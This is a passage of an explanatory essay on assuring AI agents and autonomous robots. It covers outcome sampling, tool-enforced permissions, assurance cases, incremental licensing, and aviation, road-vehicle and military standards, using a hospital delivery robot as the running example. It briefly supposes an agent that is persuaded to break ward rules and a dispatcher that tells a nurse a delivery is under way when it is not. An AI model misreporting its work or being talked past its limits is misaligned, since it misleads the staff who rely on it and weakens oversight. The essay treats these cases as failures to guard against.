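For many uses, the hospital may not need to know how an agent reaches its decisions. It can check the outcomes, collect a large sample and limit the agent's permissions. This works well for a dispatcher that only arranges deliveries of clean linen. A sensor on the cupboard can confirm each delivery, a late one does little harm, and the agent cannot unlock medicine drawers if it has no tool for doing so. If 3,000 randomly chosen real deliveries all succeed, the resulting upper limit on the failure rate, about one in 1,000, is good enough for linen. The same approach suits agents that draft messages for a nurse to approve or write proofs that a trusted program can check.

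Tools can also enforce many of the requirements. Quan and colleagues recommend this for rules about ownership, permitted values and the order of actions. In their tests with a cooperative customer, 85% of the checks were fixed rules that software could apply before a tool runs. The hospital's redirection tool could refuse every request from the wrong ward, even if the nurse had persuaded the agent.

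Testers can then use ordinary requirements-based tests on the tool. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes replacing the model's replies with prepared ones so that a test runs the same way every time. A prepared reply might contain a request to unlock the drawer while the robot is in a corridor, and the tool should reject it. Such a test checks the software around the model without depending on the model's actual behaviour.

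These measures are weaker when failures are rare but serious. A sample of 3,000 is far too small if the hospital can tolerate only one wrong delivery of a dangerous drug in a million. The measures can also miss harm that comes from a combination of permitted actions. A guard that examined one action at a time would have approved both the cabin upgrade and the later flight change, because the airline's rules allowed each. Those two actions were harmless together, but the same guard would also approve a harmful combination if each action in it were permitted.

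Permissions also do little to control what an agent tells people. Suppose the dispatcher tells a nurse that the antibiotics are on their way while the robot is still charging. The dispatcher has used no forbidden tool and the database is correct, but the nurse waits for the robot instead of sending a porter.

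## What certifiers and military test offices accept as evidence

The hospital now has four kinds of evidence about its delivery robot: tests of its designed responses, a sample of journeys, a proof about its search procedure and tests of its braking monitor. No single kind is enough to show that the robot is ready for the wards, so somebody has to decide whether the combination is. Regulators and military test offices increasingly want to see the reasoning behind that decision.

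### Claims, arguments and doubts

An assurance case consists of a claim about the system, the conditions under which the claim holds, evidence for it, and an argument that the evidence is relevant and sufficient. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are doubts that, if confirmed, would mean that the claim is false or that the evidence does not support it.

Engineers usually divide a large claim into smaller ones that they can support directly. Tate and colleagues, who use the broader term "dependability case", give the example that a claim that a drone will not crash into obstacles depends partly on aCLAIM that it can detect man-made structures in flight. The evidence may concern how developers built the system or what the system demonstrably does. Safety engineers used to rely heavily on the first kind, but it came to seem inadequate as systems in aviation and medicine grew more complex.

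An assurance case can include a traceability record, but the case also needs an argument that the requirements are sufficient and that the tests resemble real use, because the record does not show either.

If a reviewer raises a doubt, the engineers can collect more evidence, change the system or narrow the claim. Otherwise the doubt stays in the case, and the certifier has to decide whether to accept the risk.

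### A case for the delivery robot

Suppose the hospital wants to claim that, on one floor when it is dry, the robot will hit something on fewer than one journey in a million. It also wants to claim that the robot will stay out of the operating theatres and respond as designed to faults, arrivals and blocked routes.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The robot responds correctly to faults, arrivals and blocked routes | Requirements-based tests of each designed response | Two conditions may occur together in a way that no test covered |
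| Controller B never plans a route into a theatre | A proof that routes avoid blocked cells, and an inspection of all 100 cells on the map | The robot may be wrong about its own position |
| Controller B rarely drives dangerously close to an obstacle | 3,000 randomly chosen journeys | The hospital may start parking beds in new places |
| The monitor stops the robot when Controller B does so | Requirements-based tests of the braking rule, and 3,000 staged approaches | The sensor may not detect every obstacle |

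The last two rows support the claim about collisions. Suppose the robot completes its 3,000 journeys without a dangerous approach, and the monitor stops it all 3,000 times the testers drive it at an obstacle. This gives two limits, each with 95% confidence: fewer than one journey in 1,000 includes a dangerous approach, and the monitor fails fewer than one time in 1,000. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the robot will hit something on fewer than one journey in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). There is at most a 10% chance that the method has produced a wrong value for either limit, so the combined result has at least 90% confidence.

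The testers would need about 2.3 million journeys without a collision to show the same thing by testing alone, even at 90% confidence, so the argument makes nearly all of that testing unnecessary.

### The weakest step

The saving depends on the two kinds of failure being independent. A glass door that both the map and the range sensor miss would cause both kinds of failure at once. If one ward has such a door, usually open, and the robot finds it closed on one journey in 2,000, the robot's collision rate is at least 500 times the claimed limit.

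The evidence could easily fail to reveal this problem. There is a 22% chance that 3,000 random journeys would include no closed door, and the staged approaches would never reveal the problem if the testers used only foam beds. The proof would not reveal it either, because the route is legal on the map.

Once somebody thinks of the door, the hospital can fit a second type of sensor, mark the cell as blocked or exclude that ward from the claim. But no procedure guarantees that reviewers will think of every such doubt, just as engineers could not list every condition the robot might meet. Listing doubts is somewhat easier, though, because one doubt, such as "the sensor and the map may both be wrong", can cover a huge number of maps.

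The people who write a case usually want it to succeed. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people responsible for its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They treated the case as a paperwork exercise and missed the dangers it should have revealed. An independent reviewer who tries to disprove the claim offers some protection against this.

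### Licences that widen

Tate and colleagues propose that authorities license autonomous systems much as they license drivers. An authority grants a driver's licence based on evidence such as the applicant's age, training and road test. The licence permits the holder to drive certain vehicles on public roads, but does not certify that they will never crash. A robot's licence would similarly specify its missions, its surroundings and how people may use it.

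Each licence rests on a collection of assurance cases, and the authority widens the licence as evidence accumulates. In one example, a drone has trouble in high winds and near tall obstacles. Its first licence allows flights in light winds over flat ground. Later licences allow either stronger winds or ground with obstacles, and the last allows both together.

The hospital could first let its robot carry linen at night at 0.5 metres per second. If that went well, it could permit daytime deliveries of linen or night-time deliveries of medicine, and eventually medicine during the day. The robot would be useful from the start, and its early journeys would provide evidence for wider use.

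The comparison with drivers is limited because an examiner can assume more about a person than the hospital can about a robot. A road test lasts less than an hour and covers few situations, but someone who stops for a pedestrian in a red coat will also stop for one in a green coat. A neural network may not, and Controller B may plan a route straight across a wet floor. The hospital would therefore need far more evidence than an examiner does, including evidence of how the robot reaches its decisions.

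### When old evidence stops counting

Suppose the robot makes 100 journeys a day and its manufacturer updates the planner every month, so each version completes about 3,000 journeys. If only the current version's journeys count, the hospital can't claim a failure rate below about one in 1,000, even after ten years without a failure. If it could treat all 365,000 journeys from those ten years as one sample, the limit would be about one in 120,000.

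An update rarely changes everything, so some of the earlier evidence usually remains valid. If the monitor's code and the robot's brakes stay the same, for example, the tests of the braking rule still apply. Tate and colleagues want a theory of which evidence survives a change, and regard this as an open research problem. Until there is one, developers have to do the work twice, first to make the change and then to license the new design. For a system that learns in use, the authority would repeat the tests periodically, or recall the system if its decisions began to depart from the expected standard.

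A change can even hide information that testers used to have. The Boeing 787's transponder software included a check for misaligned data packets. According to Tate and colleagues, the check began as a way to judge the software, but the developers built it into the routine that handled such errors. They did not set a standard for the new routine or monitor it during testing, so they did not know how often packets were misaligned or how long the software took to recover.

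Evidence from one setting may also fail to carry over to another. Suppose the robot's brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second on a dry, level floor and half as much on a wet one. On a ramp with a slope of 1 in 20, gravity takes away another 0.49. These are the distances the robot needs to stop from 0.5 metres per second, once the brakes are on:

| Floor | Slowing (m/s each second) | Stopping distance |
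|---|---|---|
| Dry and level | 1.00 | 0.125 m |
| Dry ramp, going down | 0.51 | 0.245 m |
| Wet and level | 0.50 | 0.25 m |
| Wet ramp, going down | 0.01 | 12.5 m |

The robot would pass tests on dry ramps and on wet, level floors, and neither result would show that it can barely stop on a wet ramp. This is why the drone's separate licences for strong winds and obstructed ground do not permit it to fly over obstructed ground in strong winds.

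### Aviation

An aircraft version of Controller B would go through DO-178C like other software, with each requirement traced to its tests. Machine learning breaks this trace at the detailed design. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) explains that training produces a learned model's detailed design, which nobody can trace directly to the functions the aircraft needs. The two organisations, which write standards in America and Europe, are drafting a joint standard to address this.

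The draft keeps requirements at the level of the whole system and uses them to set targets for the model's performance and its data. If the robot used a neural network to recognise beds, engineers could require it to detect 99.9% of beds within five metres and trace that requirement to a test on many thousands of images. They could not write such a requirement for any single number inside the network, so the draft treats the model and its data processing as one unit for assurance.

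It covers only models that learn from labelled examples (supervised learning) and do not change in use. It also excludes software at levels A and B, the two most critical. A failure at level C can seriously increase the crew's workload but should not cause a crash. Developers might therefore pair a learned component with a monitor like those in ASTM F3269, so that the component's mistakes have milder consequences.

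The draft does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions serve its goal, but a later issue should. The first ballot at SAE produced about 1,800 comments, and the planned publication date of June 2026 has passed. EUROCAE's page for the responsible working group, *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is preparing broader rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly to carry out the EU's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation.

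In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) says the behaviour of learned systems "may be difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements". The agency still expects developers to define requirements and verify that the system meets them. Developers must also provide evidence about the training data, state the system's operating conditions, and monitor it in service. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA's proposal would initially limit how critical an AI system's function may be, and would bar certified systems from learning during operation.

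The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a non-binding draft concept paper that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that work with no human present. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft, explains that symbolic AI draws its own inferences from explicit knowledge, unlike a program in which people wrote every rule by hand. This is close to the difference between Controllers B and A, so an aircraft planner might eventually need evidence beyond DO-178C.

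The same post says that EASA treats the declared operating conditions as a "proxy" for traceability. Developers who cannot show which requirement led to an output can at least show that the output occurred in conditions they had declared and sampled. This is useful but weaker than a trace, because the robot may still choose a bad route across a floor with 15 parked beds, well within the declared limit of 20.

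Developers also have little guidance on how to produce the evidence. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA sets objectives for defining these conditions, but that there are no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use.

EASA says an AI tool may not need qualification if an approved organisation uses it and fully and independently verifies its outputs. This could apply to language models that write machine-checked proofs.

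### Road vehicles

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Philip Koopman was its main author, and its third edition came out in 2023. The standard is based on an assurance case, in which developers must argue that the vehicle is acceptably safe and support each claim with evidence. Someone independent must then assess the result. The standard also includes long lists of hazards and common mistakes to help developers consider doubts they might have missed.

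Under UL 4600, a test has to support a claim in the safety case, and many of these tests will still come from requirements. The standard does not prescribe particular tests or set a numerical pass mark, so two developers could submit very different evidence.

It also requires developers to keep checking their claims after the vehicle is on the road, using measurements called safety performance indicators. The hospital could do this by counting dangerous approaches. If its claim of fewer than one per 1,000 journeys is true, a month of 3,000 journeys should produce at most three on average. Eight or more would occur by chance about 1% of the time, so a count that high should lead the hospital to reopen the safety case.

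ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022) covers vehicles that cause harm even though nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work exactly as designed and still mistake a white lorry for bright sky. The standard attributes such hazards to gaps in the specification or limits in performance. Developers who follow it identify the conditions that trigger these hazards. The robot's wet floor is a hazard of this kind.

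Under ISO 21448, developers can still derive tests from requirements for scenarios they already know to be hazardous. They must also look for unknown hazardous scenarios, for example through long road trials or varied simulations, and argue that the remaining risk is low enough. Developers cannot trace a requirement to a scenario they have not thought of, so this part of the evidence depends on sampling and search. ISO 21448 excludes cyberattacks, deliberate abuse of the vehicle, and faults in electronics and software. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers those faults and requires traces from safety requirements to tests.

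### Weapons

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 governs weapons that can select and attack targets without further human involvement, and sets some rules for less autonomous ones. It does not apply to cyber weapons, mines or unarmed vehicles. The department reissued the directive in January 2023, and the department's September 2025 guidebook lists it among current policies.

The directive requires rigorous verification and realistic tests, including against opponents who adapt. Developers must show that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will stop or ask for instructions if it can't. Senior officials must approve most fully autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. The directive does not require developers to trace each requirement to a test, though other military rules and contracts may. The guidebook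 recommends assurance cases for building the overall argument.

Under the directive, any change to the weapon after initial operational testing requires new checks that its safety features still work. Testers are to identify new operating states and changes in the "state transition matrix", a table showing which states can follow which. The weapon must also be tested again if machine learning changes how it operates.

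Such a matrix works well for designed responses. The delivery robot might have five operating states: idle, planning, driving, braking and waiting for a porter. The table would then have 25 possible transitions, and testers could easily see if an update let the robot go from braking to driving without planning a new route.

An update that raised the weight of a busy cell from 1.79 to 1.81 could send the robot down a different corridor without changing any entry in the state table. Testers could define a separate state for each map and position, but nobody could write out a table that large. They would learn more about a solver by running the old and new versions on the same large set of maps and examining every map where the route changed.
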